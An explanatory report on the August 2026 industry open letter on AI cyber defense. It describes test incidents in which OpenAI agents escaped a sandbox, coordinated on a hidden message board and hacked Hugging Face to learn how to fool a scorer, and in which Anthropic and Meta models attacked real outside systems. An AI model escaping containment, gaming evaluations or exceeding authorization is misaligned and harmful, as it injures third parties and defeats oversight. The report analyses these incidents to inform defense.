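# The 2026 Open Letter on AI and Cyber Defense Signed by OpenAI, Google and Mastercard

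## What was published in August 2026, and what led to it?

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published on its website *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter on computer security signed by more than 100 companies and other organizations. The signatories include OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Google, as well as Microsoft, Mastercard and Visa. They predict that AI-assisted attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months", and they name hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet among the things at risk. They also argue that AI already gives defenders new ways to repair weaknesses that have built up over years. They use the term "defenders' window" for the time in which defenders can still use AI to get ahead.

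The open letter appeared in August and begins, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." Some accounts date it to September and quote it as "we have little time".

The signatories cite no incident, no particular AI model and no figures, so it is hard to tell from the text alone why the letter appeared when it did. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) and the New York Times article carried by The Irish Times both discussed the letter alongside several recent cases in which AI models under test had entered the computers of outside organizations. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models did this, signed the letter.

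### How a flaw becomes an attack

The letter's argument rests on a routine sequence of events in computer security. Suppose a firm sells a program that lets water utility staff check their pumps from home. Because of a mistake a programmer made years ago, the program lets a stranger in without a password in rare circumstances. The mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Until the firm learns of it, security specialists call it a zero-day vulnerability, because the firm has had zero days to fix it.

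Suppose a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately. The firm writes a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, and releases it with a public notice. The notice helps the utilities, but anyone else who reads it also learns that the old version has a hole and roughly where to look. Someone then develops an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. The first exploit is often a public proof of concept, which a researcher publishes to show that the danger is real. A criminal group adapts it and tries it on every utility it can reach.

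The exploit doesn't work against a utility that installed the patch on the first day, but the group gets into one that delayed, perhaps because patching would have meant stopping the pumps. The second utility could have protected itself in the meantime with a compensating control, a protection around a system that can't be patched yet, such as disconnecting it from the internet. These delays matter most in critical infrastructure, the systems that essential services depend on: water, power, hospitals, banking and internet traffic.

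AI can speed up both the researcher's work and the criminal's, and it matters which kind of model each of them has. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Its developer usually runs it on the developer's own computers and can refuse requests and watch for misuse. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), so anyone can run it without the developer's oversight. Either kind can work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent told to break into the pump program would try something, read the error message and try something else, for hours if necessary.

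### The break-in at Hugging Face

Worry about such agents had been growing since April, when Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and, as Entrepreneur reported, gave it to selected companies so they could fix flaws before hackers used them. In *Security in the age of agentic*, Johnson (2026), an executive at Mastercard, described the alarm the announcement caused among security specialists. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint statement that new models were changing both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote, as quoted by Crellin.

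The dominant event of the summer was an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had entered part of its production systems, and that an autonomous system of AI agents had conducted the whole operation. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and digital keys that services use to identify themselves). Staff found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets, and did not yet know whose model had powered the attack.

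Hugging Face's log of the attacker's activity held more than 17,000 events, and this disclosure is the source of the 17,000 figure that newspapers later repeated. The events were individual steps, some of them decoys, so the figure reflects how long and busy the campaign was, not how many break-ins succeeded.

Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze the log, and they finished in hours a reconstruction that would usually have taken days. Staff had first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because a request full of attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an investigator or an intruder. The company pointed out that the attacker had faced no such restriction. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines.

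On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. In each task an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure their full ability. To contain them, it relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that in this case had no direct access to the internet. But the agents could install software packages from an internal server that was connected to the internet. They found a previously unknown vulnerability in that server and used it to get online.

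From there, the agents looked for material about the test, and Hugging Face was a plausible place to find it. They used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed in public, along with further unknown flaws, to work their way into its systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI released the same day in August. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had a smaller part.

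### How many agents, and why

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and intended to isolate them from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave notes for one another on the internal package server, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

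OpenAI first explained in July that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues came to a different conclusion after examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The test's designers had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. They held back because they inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They then put most of their collective effort into finding a way to fool the scorer, and the researchers judge that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

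The scorer OpenAI used made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and OpenAI concedes that the whole campaign did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's August account is somewhat closer to this explanation, though the company still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. Its own figures fit the researchers' explanation well. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly, and had no accepted way to give up, kept going. Some continued even after noting in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

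The numbers deserve some caution. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI chose the period they studied and could remove non-public information from the text, although the three researchers say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. These limitations give little reason to doubt the general picture, since OpenAI's own report agrees on the main events and the company had no obvious motive to exaggerate them.

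The incident is only partial evidence for the letter's forecast. It leaves little doubt that agents can now find unknown flaws in well-run systems, combine them and keep up an attack for days without human direction. It is much weaker evidence of how soon criminals will do the same, because these agents used an unreleased model with reduced safeguards and a great deal of computing power. OpenAI predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities", but gave no date. The letter, which gave a timeframe of "coming months", followed a day later.

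### The warnings that OpenAI missed

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI also admits that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* put this a little more strongly, as an acknowledgment that the company could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. OpenAI's sentence doesn't go that far, but the chronology in its report makes the newspaper's reading reasonable.

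Agents first left notes for one another on the package server in mid-May, during training. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet in ways OpenAI had not intended, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, saw that agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down. Engineers investigating on 5 July found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.

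They took the server offline, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew of and reported one to the manufacturer. The tests resumed on 7 July. Within a day, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. If so, the company had much of the information it needed, but that information did not reach the people deciding whether to restart. OpenAI was also slow to detect the intrusion, and its own alarm went off on 19 July, after Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion, contained it and told the public on 16 July. Between the end of the attack and that alarm, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and notified Hugging Face.

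The company now calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It has promised to isolate its tests more strictly, do more monitoring of what agents write in their reasoning, and make its incident response more centralized. It also added Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which gives a model's stronger security abilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Hugging Face is on the list of signatories that OpenAI published with the letter.

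### The tests at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organization. Three organizations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

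All six runs used a test environment from Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. By Anthropic's account, Claude had no barrier to break, an important difference from the OpenAI case. Some press reports, including Crellin's, nevertheless describe Claude as having broken out of its testing environment.

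The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs, it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 placed harmful code on a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then wrongly concluded that everything around it was staged. The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

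Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. The models had been told to break into something and given false information about where they were. This defense is fair up to a point for the second and third incidents, though Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behavior. It fits the first incident poorly. Anthropic also sees a hopeful pattern, because the newest model was the one that stopped, but admits that three isolated cases with no controlled comparison cannot establish it.

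The victims' failure to notice the intrusions may be more relevant to the letter. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations by the time it published, and neither had detected the intrusion. The models got in through weak passwords and similar lapses, without needing complex vulnerabilities. The signatories list misconfigurations and weak authentication among the old problems when they argue that ordinary security is no longer enough, and Anthropic's smaller incidents support that argument better than the spectacular one at OpenAI.

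On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. This time, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The next day, Meta acknowledged that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had entered an outside company's systems during a security test. In a statement printed by Shepparton News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access, and that the model had then exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. The news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the model had also altered the outside company's internal systems. Meta gave far less detail than OpenAI or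 Anthropic had. A spokesperson told Osmonbekov (2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*) that a full retrospective would follow once the company had all the facts.

Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. The Anthropic and Meta cases are therefore not independent failures of containment. They do show that models from different developers will attack real systems when a test steers them toward doing so and the connection is open. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps businesses manage software vulnerabilities, told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback by how long the developers had taken to notice and by the absence of real-time monitoring.

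Politicians in Washington tended to overlook the differences between the cases. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 7 August that in each incident the models had gained internet access and planned an attack "without specific tasking direction". This describes OpenAI's agents reasonably well, but Anthropic's models had been instructed to attack a target and had a connection that someone had left open. The senator's practical questions still apply to every developer: who may approve a test with reduced safeguards, who watches it while it runs, and how soon the company tells the victims. She asked Meta to answer by 7 September and called for federal standards on how developers test such models, contain them and disclose what goes wrong.

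## Who signed the letter, and what does it ask each group to do?

OpenAI led the effort, but most signatories do not develop frontier models. Anthropic, Google and Perplexity signed alongside OpenAI. So did companies that supply the hardware and data centers that models run on, such as chip designers AMD and Arm, memory manufacturer Micron, and cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle. Many signatories sell security products and services. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos detect intruders, Okta manages employees' logins, and HackerOne connects companies with outside researchers who look for vulnerabilities.

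Banks and payment companies form another large group. Visa, Mastercard, Citi, Capital One and the Spanish bank BBVA signed, as did less familiar firms that handle very large sums, such as DTCC, which settles trades in US securities, and The Clearing House, which runs payment systems for US banks. Other signatories include the consultancies Accenture, PwC and KPMG, the insurer Zurich, General Motors, Uber, Deutsche Telekom and the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidelines. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) called the roster "unusually broad for a document of this kind".

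Reports of the number of signatories differ because the list kept growing. OODA Loop's *‘We have a limited window’* reports that 116 companies and other entities signed on the first day, while a copy of OpenAI's page from the same day has 128 names. A day later, SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* gave the figure as "nearly 130", and Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* gave it as more than 130. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) puts it at more than 150 by 3 September.

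By 29 August OpenAI had also added an invitation for other organizations to join. Submissions were "subject to approval", but OpenAI gave no criteria. Later signatories would be listed by name, without a logo.

Meta, Apple and Nvidia do not appear on the list of 27 August, and neither does any Chinese company. Some of them may have signed since, as OpenAI added more than 20 names in the following week. A company's absence doesn't show that it was invited or that it refused. Nvidia was already involved in a similar effort, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which shares open tools for protecting software and agents. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists Microsoft, Visa, SAP and several other signatories of the letter as partners. Apple and Nvidia also take part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program that gives selected organizations controlled access to Claude Mythos,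 according to IEEE ComSoc's *Gates warns of “turbulent AI era;” OpenAI calls for collective action*.

IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers, describes the coalition as predominantly American and takes the absence of the United States' main rivals as a sign that AI security will become highly politicized. The description is accurate, although European firms, including SAP, BBVA and the French consultancy Capgemini, also signed. The prediction may well come true, but a list of signatories that one US company collected is weak evidence for it.

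### Why a payment network would sign

Mastercard had been publishing warnings about AI-assisted attacks before the letter appeared. On 11 August its website carried a report from Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. The report, *AI agents are teaming up. People should too* (Fowler, 2026), explained how the company's payments and security work overlap. Mastercard owns Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company that studies what attackers are doing and warns its customers.

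Recorded Future's analysts look for scam merchants, who use AI to open convincing online shops, attract buyers through social media ads and then cheat them. Once the analysts flag a shop, Mastercard can stop payments to it. These scams can cost Mastercard's cardholders money even though nobody has broken into Mastercard. A payment network also connects many banks and shops whose security it doesn't control, so it has a reason to want all of them to improve.

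Levi Gundert, Recorded Future's chief security and intelligence officer, told the conference that defenders had "six to 12 months" before they would be overwhelmed. He reasoned that agents find vulnerabilities that people have missed for years and can combine several minor gaps to get into a protected system. Meanwhile, many organizations hesitate to use their own agents because they fear breaking something or violating privacy rules. Fowler reports no data to support the estimate, and Recorded Future sells the kind of help that Gundert recommends.

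Alissa Abdullah, Mastercard's deputy chief security officer, put more emphasis on long-neglected problems. Abdullah said companies race to be first with AI while "still dealing with baseline problems that we still haven't cleaned up", and gave the example of the software supply chain, the outside code and suppliers that a product depends on. Abdullah made these remarks 16 days before the letter, and they do not state why Mastercard signed it, but they closely match its argument.

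### The three principles

Before making any requests, the signatories set out three principles. The first is the need to recognize that "status quo security won’t be enough". Here they list familiar problems: old bugs, unpatched software, misconfigurations, weak authentication (poor checks on who is logging in) and accounts with more permissions than they need. They also mention technical debt, the repair work that piles up when an organization keeps putting off replacing aging systems. As SiliconANGLE pointed out, attackers already exploit such weaknesses without AI.

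The next principle is to give more defenders AI models with strong security skills. A water utility with one computer specialist can't employ a full-time code reviewer, but it might be able to use a model to review code. The signatories add that sharing "verified fixes lets one organization’s work help protect many others". If 100 utilities run the same pump program, one can test a fix and the other 99 can use it.

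Finally, the signatories call for a collective response across companies and countries. They write that the worldwide advance of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive: no single company should control the future". A few lines earlier, they predicted that attacks would spread because "models around the world become increasingly capable", so the optimism is surprising. Both statements can be true only if defenders gain more from the new models than attackers do, which is the assumption behind the defenders' window.

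### Requests to every organization

The signatories want the leaders of every organization to treat cyber defense as an emergency that "takes precedence over everything except critical business operations". Their requests include fixing the most dangerous weaknesses first and setting higher standards for the software organizations buy, build and use, including AI-written code.

Least privilege means that each person, program or agent gets only the access it needs for its task. In the pump program from the earlier example, an engineer who only reads the water level from home shouldn't have an account that can switch off the pumps. This limits what an intruder can do with a stolen password, though it doesn't keep the intruder out.

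Defense in depth means placing several protections one behind another, so that an attacker can't get through just because one fails. OpenAI's own tests in July showed why this is needed, because a single unknown vulnerability in the package server let the agents get online. Another barrier between the server and the internet might have stopped or slowed them.

For systems that an organization can't patch without interrupting an essential service, the signatories recommend compensating controls. The problem is common in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves, because these computers are hard to take offline. The signatories also recommend verifying that the compensating controls work. For example, a utility may believe that it has disconnected a pump controller from the internet when a supplier's forgotten remote connection still leads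 to it. The utility could check by trying to reach the controller from outside.

The signatories also give advice on cost, recommending "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and frontier models for the hardest problems. A company with millions of lines of code could have a cheap model read all of it and mark the suspicious parts, then pay for a stronger model to examine only those. The cheap model could miss a subtle flaw, which the stronger one would then never examine. The letter has no guidance on how to divide the work between them.

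### Requests to security companies and technology partners

The signatories say security companies should be "testing defenses continuously against frontier cyber capabilities". In a conventional penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a system for a few days or weeks and then write a report. The report starts to go out of date as soon as the system changes or attackers get a better tool. In continuous testing, AI agents would attack the defenses repeatedly, with the owner's permission, and the tests would be repeated with each new generation of models.

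The signatories also ask security companies to make AI-based defenses usable for operators of critical infrastructure, and to help install them and check the fixes. They want security companies to work with manufacturers and system integrators (firms that assemble equipment from different makers into a working plant), because a utility often can't change the software in its own machines. Together, these firms would develop patches and interim guidance for operators to follow until a patch is ready.

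The signatories also ask for more sharing of threat intelligence and "tested playbooks", which are written procedures for handling a certain kind of attack, including steps such as which accounts to lock first and whom to call. Much of this exchange already happens commercially. Fowler gives the example of Accenture, which relies on Google Cloud for much of the threat data it uses for its clients. Both companies signed the letter. The proposed sharing would have to reach organizations that can't afford such an arrangement.

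John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, considers this the only recommendation with "some teeth to it". In comments to CPO Magazine's *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*, Strand described it as an exchange of detections and indicators of compromise. Detections are rules that help software recognize an attack, and indicators of compromise are traces an intruder leaves behind, such as the address of a server or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The letter's signatories are less specific, mentioning only threat intelligence and playbooks. Strand wanted them to go much further and offer free intelligence feeds to everyone and free services to towns that can't pay. Some companies already do this, Strand added.

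### Requests to governments

The signatories ask governments to coordinate defense locally, nationally and internationally, and to use existing channels to share warnings and organize the response to incidents. They also ask governments to pay for cyber defense, starting with essential services that are short of staff or money. They don't specify an amount or how governments should divide the money among staff, new equipment and AI tools.

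The letter asks governments to expand trusted access programs faster, especially for the suppliers of critical infrastructure. It also calls for hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get defensive AI, practical help and authorized testing. Authorization matters because testers use much the same methods as criminals, and in many countries breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is a crime even when the intention is good.

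Donald McFarlane, an advisory board member at the security company Xcape, objected to the order of spending, telling CPO Magazine that governments should pay for basic measures before they put public money into "putting AI on top of insecure infrastructure". These measures include taking the controllers of industrial machines off the public internet, dividing networks into separate sections, keeping backups and making somebody responsible for security. The signatories would probably agree with every item, since their first principle concerns the same kind of neglect. But they don't ask for these measures to be funded ahead of AI tools, and a small utility may have to choose between the two.

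The last request to governments is to "impose costs on attackers." This could mean prosecution, sanctions or operations to disable the attackers' servers, but the signatories do not specify which.

### Requests to frontier AI companies

The signatories ask frontier AI companies to provide "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", above all to the defenders of critical infrastructure with the fewest resources. They also want these companies to build tools for observability, which is the ability to tell from a system's records what it is doing and why, and they ask for "best practices in continuous monitoring". After July, OpenAI had strong reason to include monitoring. According to Fowler, OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton said at Black Hat that the company was slowing its research to improve security, starting with closer monitoring of its agents.

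The letter also asks the companies to make agents' identities "traceable and accountable". In practice, each agent would work under its own credentials, linked to a person or company responsible for it. If an agent deleted a hospital's files, the hospital could find out which agent did it and on whose behalf. Such a system might have helped Hugging Face, which on 16 July still didn't know whose model had attacked it.

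Traceable identities would have limits, though. OpenAI's agents used credentials that Hugging Face's own users had left exposed, and an agent that logs in as someone else hides its identity even if its developer assigned it one. A criminal running an open-weight model would also have no reason to register it. Traceable identities should help more with accidents and misuse by insiders than with determined attackers.

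The signatories also ask AI companies to invest in private disclosure and verified fixes. Private disclosure means reporting a vulnerability to the software's maker before anyone else, as the researcher in the earlier example did. A verified fix is one that someone has tested, for instance by rerunning the original exploit to confirm that it now fails and checking that the software still works. Companies that use AI to search for vulnerabilities will need both. A model that finds thousands of flaws only adds to the workload of open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, unless someone also helps with the repairs.

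SiliconANGLE wrote that the list for AI developers was the longest of the four, but it is the shortest in the text that OpenAI published. SiliconANGLE also included "support during live incidents" among the requests to these companies. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* described a similar request, that AI companies open their most capable models to defenders during major cyber incidents. Neither request is in the published letter. Its closest wording is a general reference to "preparedness, response, and recovery".

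One of the signatories, John Peterson of Sophos, made a similar mistake. He praised the letter for asking organizations to automate carefully and keep people responsible for important decisions. This is sensible advice, but the letter doesn't include it either. An earlier draft with different wording could explain all three cases, though none of the three mentions one.

### What an outsider could check

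The signatories suggest that security companies measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether fixes work. These are good measures because they track results, not the number of tools sold. But none has a baseline, and nobody is assigned to collect the data. Containment speed is especially hard to measure because an organization can't time its response to an attack it hasn't noticed. When Anthropic contacted two of the organizations that its models had entered, neither had noticed the intrusion.

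For many of the other requests, outsiders could see part of the picture.

| Request | What an outsider could see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations fix their worst weaknesses | Whether some internet-facing systems still run software with a known vulnerability | The condition of systems deeper in the network |
| Organizations apply least privilege | Almost nothing | Who has access to what |
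| Security companies share threat intelligence | Free feeds, detection rules and playbooks | What they share only with customers or keep back |
| Governments fund essential services | Budgets and grants | Whether the money made a hospital or utility safer |
| Governments impose costs on attackers | Indictments and sanctions | Secret operations |
| AI companies fund and equip defenders | Announced sums and programs | How much help arrived, unless the company or recipients publish it |
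| AI companies make agents traceable | Whether an agent identifies itself to the services it uses | Whether the developer can reconstruct what it did |
| AI companies monitor their agents | Incident reports that the company chooses to publish | Warnings that staff missed or ignored |

The requests about money and publication are the easiest to check, and those about an organization's internal habits are the hardest. The request to make security "an immediate leadership priority" is the least testable, since any chief executive can claim to have done it. Independent auditors could examine permissions and monitoring records if companies gave them access, but the signatories don't propose this.

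### No deadlines, sums or targets

The letter's advice applies to its signatories too, but signing it does not commit them to anything specific. They warn of danger within months but set no deadline for action. TechInformed noted that they also do not say which of them will provide the funding and practical help they call for. Axios likewise found no commitments or specific investments.

OpenAI made commitments of its own alongside the letter, which SecurityWeek summarized. It offered subsidized access to its Daybreak security models for public bodies, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. It also offered a program in which companies can have authorized partners test their defenses with OpenAI's models and report the weaknesses privately, and it promised to keep publishing security tools and findings. A week later it also pledged $1 billion. The other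 signatories did not take on any of these commitments.

The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence* argued that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes much of the letter's advice compulsory. From 11 September 2026, the act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product. They must follow with a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. The article somewhat overstates the overlap, because these are duties to report vulnerabilities, while the signatories mainly want organizations to repair them. But unlike the letter, the act specifies who must act, what they must do and by when.

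## Are AI-enabled attacks growing as fast as the letter says?

In the text that OpenAI published, the signatories expect AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" because AI models worldwide are becoming more capable. But attacks may not grow as fast as models improve. Criminals may not get hold of better models for months, and they may use AI to commit the same amount of crime with less work. A hospital or water utility also worries about whether more attacks will succeed and do damage.

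The evidence so far is very uneven. Models have improved faster than even their testers expected. Attackers use AI, but the best-known count of intrusions shows no surge through the end of June. The attackers' use of AI may have contributed little to the huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October.

The signatories also don't define "AI-enabled". The term would cover both a scam email polished by a chatbot and a network break-in carried out by an agent without human help. If any use of AI counts, the forecast is almost certain to come true, because AI is entering every kind of desk work, including the work criminals do. It is more useful to ask whether AI lets attackers do things they couldn't do before, or do what they already did on a much larger scale.

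### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Much of the spring's alarm concerned Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the model in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI reached different conclusions about the model's ability to exploit known vulnerabilities and its ability to find new ones.

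For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Most of them test whether a model can build a working exploit. The best models' scores had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Skeptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which had come out without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that part of the disagreement arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several tests had also become too easy, so strong models of quite different ability could all score near the maximum.

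The evidence is less clear for finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded each month across 21 organizations. The total was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. A much better model could explain the increase, but so could more spending, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

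The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came close to testing this. They had reportedly already run several AI tools over their code, which is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it went deeper than the earlier tools. One project isn't enough to settle the question, and there was little left for any model to find in code that so many people had already searched. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are dangerous. The four false alarms at curl fit poorly with the first of these advantages, though the maintainers did say that false alarms were few.

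The skill with exploits matters more to the letter's forecast, because attackers can already learn where to look from a patch notice. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, organizations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### From undefended networks to Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete. Its staff estimate how long each task would take a human expert, and they timed real experts on over a third of the tasks. They then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model.

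In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At the newer rate, the length would multiply by almost 6 in a year, rather than by about 2.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

AISI couldn't tell by how much, because its tasks had become too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could read and write on each task. The direction of the trend is clear, but the exact doubling time is uncertain because there are so few long tasks and few human timings for them. AISI points out that METR found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for software tasks in general.

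The institute also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. In the spring it had two, both small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. AISI warned that these results do not show how models would fare against defended systems.

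To get closer to an answer, the institute spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. It published the first results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, protected traffic between machines, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software on the machines that watches for malicious activity. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

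Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted by its designers for models to find. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it. The oldest, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a smaller part in the attack on Hugging Face in July. The models began with a connection to the network but no account on it, and AISI told them only to take administrative control of the research section.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
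|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long as this headline figure. Even at $168, the cost of a run is trivial for a criminal group. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

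How the models worked may matter as much as their score. They formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Defenders can stop an attacker limited to tools they know, but they are less likely to stop one that improvises.

AISI listed many caveats, some of them serious. It had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was monitoring the network, so a model could work for 15 hours without anyone noticing and cutting it off. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The last two problems mean the result somewhat overstates what the models could do against the network as designed.

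The effect of other differences from real companies is harder to judge. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which most organizations rely on. But it also had no employees for an attacker to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that make many real networks easier to enter. AISI adds that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

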